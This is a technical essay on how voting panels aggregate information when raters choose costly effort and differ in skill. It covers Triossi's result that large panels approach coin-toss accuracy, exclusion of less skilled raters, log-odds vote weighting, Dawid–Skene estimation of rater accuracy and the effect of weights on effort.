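Unequal stakes rule out any informative equilibrium. Suppose A is the better choice for a rater with no information. Almost all raters on a large panel are uninformed, and if they all voted for A, a tie would be so unlikely that the few who looked would learn almost nothing. No one would vote for B on signals that weak. An informative equilibrium therefore requires uninformed raters to be indifferent between A and B, which is possible only if a tie is itself evidence for B.

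The previous section gave the condition for this when raters are equally skilled. With x̄ in place of x, and δ now standing for the surplus of blind votes for A as a share of the panel, it becomes

8n·δ·x̄ = ln(initial odds in favour of A).

When raters are equally skilled and costs are quadratic, x is proportional to 1/√n, so δ can also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. When skill is unequal, n·x̄ stays bounded, so δ must stay above some fixed level for the equation to balance. But if A has a fixed percentage lead, the chance of a tie falls exponentially as the panel grows, and effort falls with it. The equation then cannot balance, because the left side goes to zero while the right side does not.

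In the numerical example, almost any initial leaning rules out informative equilibria. With equal rewards in both states and 101 raters, none exist if the initial chance that A is better is 50.4 percent or higher. With 10,001 raters, 50.04 percent is already too high. Real raters will rarely be so evenly balanced before they look at the evidence.

If A is better three times out of four, the natural outcome on a large panel is that everyone votes for A without looking. The group is then right 75 percent of the time, which beats a coin but is no better than choosing A without a vote. Heese's equally skilled panels could fall into a similar pattern, but they could also reach a high-effort equilibrium when C′(0) = C″(0) = 0. Under the conditions of Triossi's theorem, a large panel has no better informative equilibrium to move to.

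### How cheap information would have to be

The graph also shows for which costs a panel's majority can do better than a coin. Suppose that marginal cost near zero behaves like x^k + α^t, where x is quality and α is type, in units that make both coefficients one. Marginal cost stays low for longer as quality rises if k is higher, and as skill declines if t is higher.

The cutoff type is now (p·r)^(1/t), and the most skilled rater reaches quality (p·r)^(1/k). The line between these two points may be curved, but its shape stays the same as p falls. To see this, measure type as a fraction u of the cutoff. Average quality is then

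x̄ ≈ f(0) × (p·r)^(1/k + 1/t) × ∫₀¹ (1 − u^t)^(1/k) du,

and the integral is a fixed number that does not depend on p. For k = t = 1 it equals 1/2, the area of the triangle.

Whether aggregation works depends on the exponent s = 1/k + 1/t. If s is above one, √N·x̄ falls to zero and aggregation fails. If s equals one, x̄ is proportional to p and aggregation is partial. If s is below one, aggregation is full, for the same reason as in the equal-skill case with c = 0.

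The next table applies the rule with r = 1 and types spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Marginal cost near zero | Exponent s | N = 101 | N = 10,001 | N = 1,000,001 | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + α | 2 | 52.5% | 50.3% | 50.03% | failed |
| x + α², or x² + α | 3/2 | 61.2% | 53.8% | 51.2% | failed |
| x² + α² | 1 | 80.8% | 80.6% | 80.6% | partial |
| x² + α³ | 5/6 | 88.0% | 91.5% | 94.2% | full |

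The simpler models are special cases of the rule. When raters are equally skilled, they all look, so the width is fixed and 1/t drops out. This leaves s = 1/k, which reproduces the three equal-skill cases. When only one quality is available, the height is fixed and 1/k drops out.

The exponent also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the cost function. Halving the incentive multiplies average quality by 2^(−s), and a large panel can beat a coin only if this reduces average quality by no more than half. An organiser could check this by varying a small bonus for a correct group decision and measuring accuracy across all raters, including those who stop trying. The bonus has to be small because raters who respond weakly to a cut from ten dollars to five may respond strongly to a cut from ten cents to five.

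Unlike α, which is only a label, t describes how common low-cost raters are. The share of raters for whom the first bit of information costs less than some small amount m is proportional to m^(1/t). With t = 1, halving the incentive halves the number of willing raters. With t = 3, the number falls by only 21 percent, because the first bit costs many raters almost nothing. Full aggregation needs a pool with many such raters and a marginal cost that stays low as quality rises.

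When the marginal cost is x² + α², the curve on the graph is a quarter circle with radius √(p·r), so x̄ = (π/4)·p·r if types are evenly spread. With r = 1, the majority's accuracy tends to 80.6 percent. Equally skilled raters with marginal cost x² would reach full aggregation.

For some costs of this kind, Triossi's working paper derives an average quality proportional to p·log(1/p), which falls slightly more slowly than p and would give full aggregation. The logarithm does appear if marginal cost includes α·x and either x² or α² is missing, and a large panel then reaches full aggregation. It does not appear if marginal cost consists of x², α² and possibly a multiple of α·x, because measuring both x and α in units of √p takes out a factor of p and leaves a finite number. The coin-toss theorem does not depend on this step.

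### What the result depends on

A higher stake delays the majority's fall towards a coin's accuracy as the panel grows, but doesn't prevent it. In the example with cost 2x² + αx, the majority's advantage over a coin on a large panel is about 0.06·r²/√N, where r is the stake and N is the number of raters. Raising the stake from 1 to 10 lifts the accuracy of 101 raters from 50.6 to 79 percent. At a stake of 10, however, accuracy is only 56 percent with 10,001 raters and 50.6 percent with about a million, so the tenfold stake offsets a 10,000-fold increase in panel size. The theorem concerns panels that grow without limit, so a moderate panel with a lot at stake can still do well. Triossi (2016), in *Assessing the Extent of Democratic Failures*, likewise found that elections can aggregate a meaningful amount of information even when Condorcet's theorem fails.

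When everyone must vote, nearly all the noise comes from raters who have not looked at what they are judging. Martinelli (2011), in *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections*, let voters abstain in a model with one fixed signal quality. He found that large electorates can then almost always reach the right answer, if all voters are rational and some can learn with almost no effort. Triossi instead considered excluding less skilled voters, which also raises a large panel's accuracy above one half.

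The theorem assumes that raters of the same type behave alike. If the engineers could assign roles, 50 of them could always vote for A, another 50 could always vote for B, and the last one could look and decide. The last engineer's vote would always determine the outcome, so she would make as much effort as a lone rater. In the numerical example, the group would then be right 62.5 percent of the time at any panel size.

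Nobody has a reason to break this agreement. A member who is supposed to vote for A can change the outcome only when the decider has also voted for A. To improve on the decider's vote, she would have to collect better evidence, and the improvement would not be worth the effort. In effect, the members delegate the decision to the decider, though they all still vote. Someone has to assign the roles, which is practical in a committee but not among thousands of anonymous raters.

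The calculation of p treats blind votes as independent coin tosses, but uninformed raters may share a mood or react to the same headline. Suppose every blind vote has the same probability of going to A, but that probability could be anything between 45 and 55 percent. On a panel of 10,001, the chance of a tie is then about one in 1,000, compared with eight in 1,000 for fair coins. *Altruism and Voting* uses the same kind of uncertainty about how others will vote, which makes p fall as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With a linear marginal cost, average quality would then fall as 1/N². Even equally skilled raters with quadratic costs would lose their partial aggregation.

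The effect of correlation between the signals of those who do look is harder to assess. Correlated raters share errors, but correlation also changes what can be inferred from a tie and how much another signal is worth. Triossi left correlation and communication between voters as open questions.

If even the best rater finds the first bit of information costly, everyone on a large enough panel guesses, just as they would if they were equally skilled.

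A group of raters who all have exactly α = 0 would help, because their number does not shrink as the incentive falls. If they make up a share m of the panel in the numerical example, they contribute m·p/4 to average quality, and on a large panel everyone else's contribution is negligible by comparison. Aggregation is then partial, but the gain is small: a large panel is right 51.6 percent of the time with m = 10 percent, and 58 percent of the time with m = 50 percent.

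The coin-flip result assumes that raters have no personal interest in being right. Suppose instead that each rater takes pride in being right herself, and that this is worth v to her. Her incentive to learn is then p·r + v, which no longer falls to zero as the panel grows, so the majority's accuracy tends to one.

The panel size needed depends heavily on how skill is distributed. When v is one hundredth of the stake, the accuracy of a panel of 10,001 equally skilled raters with cost 2x² rises from 64.5 to 79 percent. With unequal skill, it rises only from 50.06 to 50.3 percent, because average quality depends on the square of the incentive, and the square of one hundredth is one ten-thousandth. A panel with unequal skill would need about 1.6 billion members to be right 84 percent of the time, or about 160,000 if v were a tenth of the stake.

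Concern for the other members has a much stronger effect. In *Altruism and Voting*, this concern multiplies the perceived benefit of voting by the number of voters, and the same reasoning applies to the benefit of looking. If each rater on a panel of 10,001 values every other member's gain at 1 percent of her own, she has 101 times the usual incentive to look for any given p. In the numerical example, the panel's accuracy rises from 50.06 to 94 percent.

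## Restricting the panel to the most skilled

If guesses by unskilled raters outweigh the information that skilled raters gather, an organiser could leave the unskilled off the panel. Triossi analysed this remedy in a model where the organiser knows everyone's skill type and admits only the most skilled, those with types between 0 and a cutoff β. A large panel can then do better than a coin flip, but only if the organiser lowers β as the panel grows.

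A fixed cutoff fails even if the organiser always excludes the least skilled 90 percent. Those who remain still differ in skill, so the coin-toss theorem applies to them too. Highly skilled raters are ten times as common on the panel, which slows the decline in accuracy but doesn't stop it. The range of types willing to look shrinks in proportion to p, so the cutoff has to shrink at least as fast, in proportion to 1/√N.

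### Fewer guesses and more effort

Excluding less skilled raters removes random votes and gives the remaining raters more reason to look. In the running example, with cost 2x² + αx, about 80 raters on a panel of 10,001 look, and the majority is right 50.06 percent of the time.

If the organiser kept only the 81 most skilled raters and they looked no harder than before, their majority would be right 50.7 percent of the time. The correct option's expected lead would still be 0.08 votes, but its standard deviation would fall from 50 votes to 4.5.

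Members of the smaller panel would look much harder, because each one's chance of casting the deciding vote is 8.3 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Each member's accuracy rises to about 52 percent, and the majority is right 64 percent of the time. Removing the guesses multiplies the majority's advantage over a coin flip by about 11, and the extra effort then multiplies it by about 20.

Everyone in the example gains, including the 9,920 people who lose their votes. They get a correct decision 64 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, without making any effort. The 81 who keep their votes each put in effort equivalent to less than a thousandth of the stake.

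### The limit on what exclusion can achieve

When everyone on the panel looks, a rater of type α reaches quality (p·r − d·α)/c, as before. Averaging over the types between 0 and β gives

x̄ ≈ (p·r − d·β/2)/c.

A lower cutoff therefore raises average quality. If β falls faster than p, the second term becomes negligible and x̄ approaches p·r/c, which is what a panel of only type-0 raters would choose. It cannot go higher, because no type learns with less effort than type 0. So a large restricted panel can at best match Martinelli's limit for equally skilled raters, Φ(k) with k/φ(k) = 4r/c.

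In the example, that ceiling is 64.5 percent. If the organiser sets β so that the least skilled member is only just willing to look, average quality is half as high and a large panel is right 57.8 percent of the time. Halving that cutoff raises the figure to 61.3 percent.

Triossi's working paper gives a higher ceiling, which would be 69.9 percent here. It puts average quality at one and a half times p·r/c, although even the most skilled member reaches only p·r/c. The proof appears to add the term in β where it should subtract it. The plus sign also reverses the advice about the cutoff, making it best for the organiser to admit everyone willing to look. In the abstract of the published article, Triossi claims only that exclusion partially corrects the inefficiency, which is true with either constant.

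Excluding less skilled raters therefore removes the loss due to unequal skill but not the loss due to free riding. In the example, an unrestricted panel of 101 is right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for 101 raters at α = 0. The unrestricted panel could reach 98 percent if its members could commit to the effort that served them best, so even perfect selection recovers only about 14 of the 47 percentage points lost. Selection can bring a large panel's accuracy close to 100 percent only if the cost curvature c is zero, the same condition that applies when raters are equally skilled.

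Triossi analysed the restricted panel only for equal expected stakes in the two states, but restricting the panel also makes it less sensitive to an initial leaning. With 101 raters of all types, informative equilibria disappear once the initial chance that A is better reaches 50.4 percent. Solving the conditions for effort and for a tie together shows that, on a very large panel of raters at α = 0, informative equilibria exist up to about 61 percent. Below that point there are two, one with more effort than the other, much as in Heese's model. Near that point, the panel is right about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for choosing A without a vote.

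### How many to select from a given pool

Large panels of highly skilled raters require very large pools. In the example, the organiser needs a pool of about 1,300 people to fill a panel of 101 with people who are all willing to look. A panel of 10,001 needs a pool of about 1.3 million, because the panel is 100 times larger and the cutoff admits only a tenth as large a share of the pool.

Most organisers have a fixed pool, so a tighter cutoff also means a smaller panel. The next table shows what happens when an organiser selects different numbers of the most skilled people from a pool of 10,001.

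| Members selected | Share of members who look | Average accuracy of a member | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 61.8% | 67.4% |
| 11 | 100% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| 101 | 100% | 51.7% | 63.8% |
| 401 | 98% | 50.5% | 57.6% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 50.0% | 50.06% |

The best panel here is a single rater. As the panel grows from 1 to 101 members, accuracy falls mainly because of free riding. Beyond about 400 members, most of the loss in accuracy comes from unequal skill, because many of the raters admitted no longer look at what they are rating.

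A panel of many raters can do better than the most skilled rater alone if marginal cost stays low for longer as quality rises. Suppose the cost is x³ + αx and the stake is 0.1875, so that the most skilled rater would again be right 75 percent of the time alone. The best panel from the same pool then has about 60 members, or 0.6 percent of the pool, and is right 81.5 percent of the time. A panel of all 10,001 raters would be right 50.2 percent of the time.

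### Why models with fixed accuracy favour larger panels

The best panel is much larger in models that treat accuracy as fixed. In *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) asked how many of a population's most accurate members should vote on a question with one right answer. In their model, a member's accuracy does not depend on the panel's size, and voting costs nothing. If accuracies are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the best panel contains between about 17 percent (3 − 2√2) and 50 percent of a large population. In their simulations, the best share was near 25 percent.

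For example, the members of a population of nine might be right 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 10 percent of the time. The best one alone is right 90 percent of the time, and a majority of the best three is right 90.2 percent of the time. Adding the next two, who are right 60 and 50 percent of the time, can change the result in only two ways. If only one of the three is right and both newcomers are right, the majority becomes right, which adds 2.8 percentage points. If exactly two of the three are right and both newcomers are wrong, the majority becomes wrong, which subtracts 8.0 points. The panel of five is therefore right only 85 percent of the time, and the panel of all nine is right 50 percent of the time.

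Revel and colleagues derived their bounds by repeating this comparison for panels of every size. If nobody is right more often than some probability H, then adding two people always helps as long as each is right more often than

1/(1 + √((1 − H)/H)).

With H = 90 percent, the threshold is 75 percent. The best panel remains a fixed share of the population because the number of people above the threshold grows with the population, and each pair of them still reduces the chance of error a little.

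But the improvements soon become tiny, so even a modest cost of voting outweighs them. *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018) models voters as divided into groups that each choose one representative. If the cost of voting is the same for any number of representatives, the best number is again proportional to the population. But if the cost rises as a power of the number of representatives, and the benefit of a correct decision rises as a power of the population, the best number grows no faster than the logarithm of the population.

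The logarithm arises because error falls by a roughly constant factor with each added representative. If each is right 75 percent of the time, one more cuts the chance of a wrong decision by about 13 percent. Sixteen more cut it to a tenth of its original value, so a decision that matters ten times as much justifies only about 16 more representatives. If larger groups can find representatives who are almost never wrong, a bounded number is enough.

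Neither model lets representatives make less effort because others are on the panel, which explains most of the difference between their advice and Triossi's. In the running example, raters deciding alone would be right between 50 and 75 percent of the time, depending on their skill. Suppose an organiser measured these accuracies and took them as fixed. The threshold rule of Revel and colleagues would put everyone above about 63 percent on the panel, which is at least 46 percent of the pool. The organiser might reasonably select the top half of the 10,001 raters and expect their majority to be almost always right. But those 5,001 people would make so little effort once on the panel that their majority would be right only 50.2 percent of the time.

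The choice between the two kinds of model depends on whether raters' accuracy varies with the effort they choose to make. A radiologist who reads every scan with the same care is about equally accurate on a panel of any size, but an engineer's accuracy can vary with the size of the panel if the engineer decides how long to spend on each file.

Even when each person's accuracy is fixed, a small panel can beat the whole population if average accuracy is close to one half. Revel and colleagues proved this for accuracies spread evenly over a range that ends at 100 percent. In a large population of n people, the single best member is more accurate than the whole population if average accuracy exceeds one half by less than about 0.41·√(ln n/n), and the whole population is more accurate if the excess is above 0.71·√(ln n/n). For 10,000 people, the thresholds are about 51.2 and 52.1 percent.

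### Evidence on select crowds

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the estimates of the top few. They compared this average with the top-ranked judge's estimate and with the average of all the judges' estimates. They used about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures from 40 experimental data sets, and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009.

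The average of the top three to six judges was almost always more accurate than the top-ranked judge, and it regularly beat the average of a much larger crowd. A small group leaves out the weakest judges, and its members' errors can still offset each other, which can't happen with a single judge. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), the final published version, recommends using five judges.

Later work on forecasting supports the same conclusion. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared small crowds of elite forecasters with larger crowds of less accomplished ones, in both prediction markets and prediction polls, which collect forecasters' probability estimates and combine them. The elite crowds were more accurate in both. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, so the choice of forecasters mattered more than the method of combining their answers.

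These results support selection, but the 2012 study tests only one of its two effects, the removal of poor judgements. The judges gave their estimates privately and independently before the researchers decided whose to count, so selection could not make anyone try harder. The judges also did not share a group reward, so they had no reason to free ride. If a panel with a shared stake behaves as Triossi's model predicts, selection should help it more than these data suggest, because its members would also try harder on a smaller panel.

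Averages of numbers also keep information that majority votes discard, so the advice to select five people does not carry over directly to yes-or-no questions.

### The case for exclusion and its premises

An organiser who wants to act on these results has to assume four things:

1. Skill can be measured.
2. People who did well in the past will make enough effort on the new panel.
3. The selected raters' errors are independent enough to cancel.
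4. Accuracy is the only aim.

**Measuring skill.** People are poor at spotting the best judge in a group. Mannes and colleagues report that people often rely on confidence or talkativeness, neither of which is a good guide to accuracy. Past performance is a better guide, but collecting records of it costs money, especially if the organiser needs results from several periods.

Using a small panel partly answers this objection because the organiser needs to find only some of the better raters, not the very best one. Mistakes in selection also do limited harm in the model. In the running example, accuracy falls from 64.5 to 62 percent if a fifth of a large panel are people whom the organiser has misjudged and who are no more skilled than the general pool. It falls to 58 percent if half the panel is misjudged.

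Selection also needs a large enough pool of people. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends select crowds when perhaps 30 to 100 people are available and their past judgements can be ranked. With only a handful of people, the organiser gains little by excluding any of them.

A good record may be partly luck. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in the second half of 2005, but his forecasts of growth and inflation for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd.

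In the model with costly effort, even a skilled rater has less reason to make an effort on a larger panel, which is a more basic problem that better records would not solve. The most skilled rater in the example is right 75 percent of the time alone, 62 percent on a panel of three and 52 percent on a panel of 101, although her skill is the same in all three cases. An organiser who selects people by their solo accuracy and then puts them on a large panel will find their individual judgements less accurate than expected.

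Records from large panels have the opposite defect of hiding differences in skill. On a panel of 10,001, the most skilled rater is right about 50.2 percent of the time. The organiser would need about 250,000 past questions to distinguish her from someone who guesses by a gap of two standard errors. If she had decided alone, 16 would have been enough. Organisers should therefore test skill on questions where each person's own answer matters, and then keep the panel small enough that each answer still matters.

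**Independent errors.** Experts often share training, data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Mannes and colleagues note that a less expert but more independent panel can therefore beat a more expert one. If each judge's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of m judges has an error variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If five experts each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.6, their average has an error variance of 0.68. Five less accurate judges, each with an error variance of 1.69 but a correlation of only 0.1, have an average with an error variance of 0.47. The less accurate judges do better together because their errors are less correlated and so cancel more when averaged.

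Correlation doesn't always favour a larger panel, though. Adding more experts of the same kind can never bring the variance below v·ρ, which is 0.6 here, and the first five already bring it to 0.68. When people in a pool share most of their errors, the average of a few of them is nearly as accurate as the average of the whole pool. The organiser then gains more by choosing people with different methods than by adding members from the same pool.

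People disputed whether accuracy should be the only aim long before the mathematics was developed. John Stuart Mill objected to a constitution that declared "ignorance to be entitled to as much political power as knowledge", and wanted to give educated citizens more votes. David Estlund called this family of views *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, and rejected it. He argued that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule over others, who may reasonably disagree about who knows better. Jason Brennan took an intermediate position in 2009, arguing that nobody should lose the right to vote but that people who lack the necessary competence should choose not to use it.

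Triossi's model cannot settle this dispute because all its raters want the same outcome, so those who lose their votes have no separate interests for the others to neglect. This is true of the engineers, who would all prefer the bridge to stand. In an election, the people excluded may want different things from those who decide for them, and the skill test may be a pretext for excluding them. Southern US states used literacy tests from the late nineteenth century until 1965, largely to keep Black citizens from voting.

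Some people may also value having a vote for its own sake, or accept a decision more readily if they took part in it. Revel and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results and warn against designing political institutions from mathematics alone. These considerations may matter little for a technical panel, but an electorate has good reason to put them ahead of a gain in accuracy.

Triossi offered another reading of the result, in which a society educates its members until everyone's type is below β instead of excluding those whose type is above it. Either way, the panel has the same distribution of skill and the majority is equally accurate. Triossi considers this reading closer to Rousseau, who thought that the people decide well only if they have adequate information.

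The two policies are equivalent only for panels of the same size. Excluding raters from a fixed pool also shrinks the panel, which reduces free riding, while educating them leaves everyone voting. If all 10,001 raters in the example reached the highest skill, their majority would be right 64.5 percent of the time, less often than the single most skilled rater would be when judging alone.

Education also has to be very effective before it helps a large panel. Halving every rater's α would raise the accuracy of the 10,001-rater panel from 50.06 to only 50.13 percent. For everyone to be willing to look, the highest type would have to fall from 1 to about 0.008, and further still for a larger panel. The model leaves out the cost of teaching, although education may be worth having for reasons unrelated to the vote.

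## Unequal votes: weighting by skill and letting the uninformed abstain

A top-rater panel gives each person one vote or none. A member who is right 90 percent of the time counts no more than one who is right 60 percent of the time, and what the excluded raters know goes unused. An organiser who knows each rater's accuracy can do better by giving more accurate raters more votes.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

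Suppose that raters make independent errors and the two options are equally likely to be right. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is then

log(q/(1 − q)).

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) established this rule.

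The weighting rule follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone votes, the odds that A is better are 1 to 1. If a rater is right with probability q, a vote for A is q/(1 − q) times as likely when A is better as when B is. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), and a vote for B divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has weight log(q/(1 − q)), and A is more likely to be better exactly when the weights behind A add up to more than the weights behind B. No rule can be right more often than one that always chooses the likelier option.

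With natural logarithms, a rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, about 5.4 times as much as the 60-percent rater. If one option was more likely from the start, the logarithm of the initial odds is added to the sum like one more vote.

For example, two panels of five raters might differ only in their fifth member. The other four raters on each panel are each right 60 percent of the time and have a combined weight of 1.62.

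| Accuracy of the fifth rater | Her weight | What the best rule does | Best rule right | Simple majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | follows her always | 90% | 78.6% |
| 80% | 1.39 | follows her unless all four others disagree | 80.5% | 75.2% |

The weights need not be exact. With these four colleagues, equal votes are best if the fifth rater's accuracy is between 50 and 69 percent. Between 69 and 83.5 percent, the best rule is to follow her vote unless all four others disagree with her. Above 83.5 percent, the best rule is to follow her vote alone. An organiser who mistakes the 80-percent rater for a 90-percent one loses half a percentage point of accuracy.

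Less accurate raters can help even when they rarely decide the outcome. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two raters who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the stronger raters alone. The optimal weights raise this to 92.7 percent by letting the three weaker raters break ties between the two stronger ones. In other groups, optimal weighting produces the same decisions as equal votes. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines when the best rule reduces to a simple majority of everyone, or of the most competent members. For an odd-sized panel, equal votes are optimal if the less accurate half, including the middle rater, has more combined optimal weight than the rest.

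Errors in the weights matter more on a large panel. Romaniega Sancho models a real weight as the ideal one plus a random error. For raters close to a coin toss, the ideal weight is about 4x, where x is signal quality. In the running example with cost 2x² + αx and 10,001 raters, exact weights would raise the majority's accuracy from 50.06 to 50.8 percent if nobody changed their effort. But if the organiser estimated each weight from a rater's past answers, they would need about 140,000 answers per rater to match equal votes. With fewer answers, the errors in 10,001 weights would outweigh the contribution of the few raters who know anything.

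### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers to the past questions either, but the organiser can use agreement between raters instead. If two independent raters have signal qualities x₁ and x₂, and are equally accurate whichever option is right, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2x₁x₂. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 66 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and 2 and 3 on 54 percent. Their accuracies must then be either 90, 70 and 60 percent or 10, 30 and 40 percent. To choose between the two, the organiser has to assume that the raters are on the whole better than chance.

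Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a general method. They had medical records in mind, where several observers may record a fact about a patient and nobody knows the true value. For two options, the method works as follows:

1. For each question i, take the share of raters who chose A as a first estimate of Tᵢ, the probability that A is right.
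2. Estimate how often each rater chooses A when A is right. This is the sum of Tᵢ over the questions on which she chose A, divided by the sum of Tᵢ over all the questions she answered. Do the same for B with 1 − Tᵢ, and take the average of Tᵢ as the share of questions on which A is right.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate every Tᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

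If a rater has the same accuracy q for both options, step 3 gives her vote the weight log(q/(1 − q)). *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) accordingly describes the method as an approximation to the optimal weighting that doesn't require knowing the true answers. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first estimate is bad, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes a better first estimate from statistics of the raters' joint answers. A single round of steps 2 and 3 is then enough to reach the best possible rate of error.

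The Dawid–Skene method gains most when raters err in different ways on different options. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators, three of whom labelled each item. A simple majority and a vote weighted by each annotator's overall reliability both recovered 85.4 percent of the labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7 percent. A weighted vote of three differs from a simple majority only if one rater outweighs the other two, which rarely happens unless their accuracies are far apart. In another simulation, which included two adversarial annotators and let error rates depend on the true label, both kinds of vote recovered 79.4 percent and Dawid–Skene 88.1 percent.

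Because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, shared errors can make it worse than a simple majority. Suppose six of nine raters are careful and right 70 percent of the time, while the other three always pick the longer of two answers, and length has nothing to do with correctness. A simple majority is right about 70 percent of the time. But the three careless raters always agree with one another, so they match the majority more often than the careful raters do. The method gives them more weight, which moves the estimated answers towards theirs and raises their weight again. Eventually they decide every question, and the panel is right half the time.

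Careless raters do less damage if they guess independently. They agree with other raters no more often than chance predicts, so the method can discard them even when they are the majority. It still needs at least three raters who know something. With one careful rater and any number of guessers, no pair agrees more than half the time, so the method can't identify the careful one.

Adding raters does not remove the errors they share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies panels whose members tend to err together, such as language models with similar training. It proves that a rule which assumes independence can keep getting a constant fraction of questions wrong as the panel grows, even if every member is better than chance. On some questions nearly every member gives the wrong answer, and the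 rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A rule that accounts for the dependence can bring the error to zero in the same setting.

Raters share some errors because some questions are hard for everyone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. If the organiser knows which raters think alike, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping them into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc by its accuracy as if it were one person.

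### How weights change effort

Optimal weights give raters no reason to misreport what they believe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved this in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* If a rater could improve the group's decision by voting against her signal, the organiser could have built that reversal into the rule, so the rule would not have been optimal. When skills differ and votes are equal, raters can sometimes help the group by misreporting. Suppose an expert is always right and two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If the colleagues agree that one will always vote for A and the other for B, their votes cancel and the expert decides, so the majority is always right.

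This guarantee takes each rater's accuracy as given. If accuracy depends on effort, the weights affect it, because a rater with more votes is more likely to decide the outcome. On a large panel where nobody dominates, the chance that rater i decides is proportional to

wᵢ/√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

Raising one rater's weight increases her own chance and, through the denominator, reduces everyone else's.

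Takagi (2018), in *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees*, gives an example with five jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time but can raise this to 80 percent at a cost of a tenth of the stake. With equal votes, a juror's vote decides the outcome 34.6 percent of the time, so the extra accuracy is worth only 6.9 percent of the stake to her. Nobody pays for it, and the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. If one juror gets three votes, her votes decide the outcome 84.5 percent of the time, and she pays because the extra accuracy is now worth 16.9 percent of the stake to her. The benefit to each colleague from paying falls to 1.9 percent.

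The result is the second panel in the table above, which has one rater at 80 percent and four at 60 percent and is right 80.5 percent of the time. Three votes is also the right number for its most accurate member, although she is no more able than her colleagues. Takagi found that unequal votes can be best for equally able people when the cost of better information is moderately high. If information is free, equal votes are always best for them.

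Weights can thus create the differences in accuracy that seem to justify them. Suppose 1,001 equally skilled raters have quadratic costs and r/c = 0.25, and 500 of them are arbitrarily given two votes each. In equilibrium, those 500 are right 50.7 percent of the time and the others 50.4 percent. The 500 exceed chance by twice as much, so two votes each seems to be exactly the right weight for them. An organiser who infers ability from these records will wrongly conclude that they are more skilled. The panel as a whole is right 64.5 percent of the time, the same as with equal votes.

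When raters really do differ in skill, it can be useful that their effort responds to weights. In the running example with 10,001 raters, suppose the organiser somehow knows everyone's accuracy under equal votes and sets the weights to match. The most skilled rater's chance of deciding the outcome rises from 0.8 percent to about 14 percent, and her accuracy rises from 50.2 to 53.6 percent. The panel is then right about 64 percent of the time, rather than the 50.8 percent expected from the old accuracies. Most of the gain comes from extra effort, as it did when the organiser kept only the 81 most skilled raters.

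Takagi showed that giving one rater a heavier vote can make the other raters' votes more likely to matter if the panel is large and accurate, so it does not always discourage them. On a panel of 101 raters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the correct side usually wins comfortably. Giving one rater nine votes raises each colleague's chance of casting the deciding vote from 1.0 to 1.8 percent, because the count comes much closer to a tie when she is wrong.

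*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes deriving weights from a short test on the question at hand. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue, review one another's questions and answer a selection that they neither wrote nor reviewed. Their scores set their voting weights, within fixed limits. This needs no long track record, but short tests are noisy. On a ten-question test, someone who knows 60 percent of the answers will match or beat someone who knows 80 percent about 22 percent of the time.

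Manfredi proved that if competence varies and weights rise with it, the average weighted vote becomes more accurate. This does not guarantee a better group decision, because concentrating votes also leaves fewer errors to cancel. If 501 people have accuracies spread evenly between 55 and 65 percent, their simple majority is almost certain to be right. The 51 best are more accurate on average, but their majority is right only 98.5 percent of the time. To assess the accuracy of the group's decision, Manfredi relies on numerical comparisons with 501 voters and ten-question tests. In these comparisons, weighting helps most when average competence is close to one half and individual competence varies widely.

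The model leaves out effort and strategic behaviour, so it cannot show whether people would study harder for such a test or game it. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) does let weight depend on effort. The voters are representatives on a blockchain network who attract more delegated votes by working harder. But these representatives care only about their pay, so they do not work harder to gain influence over the decision.

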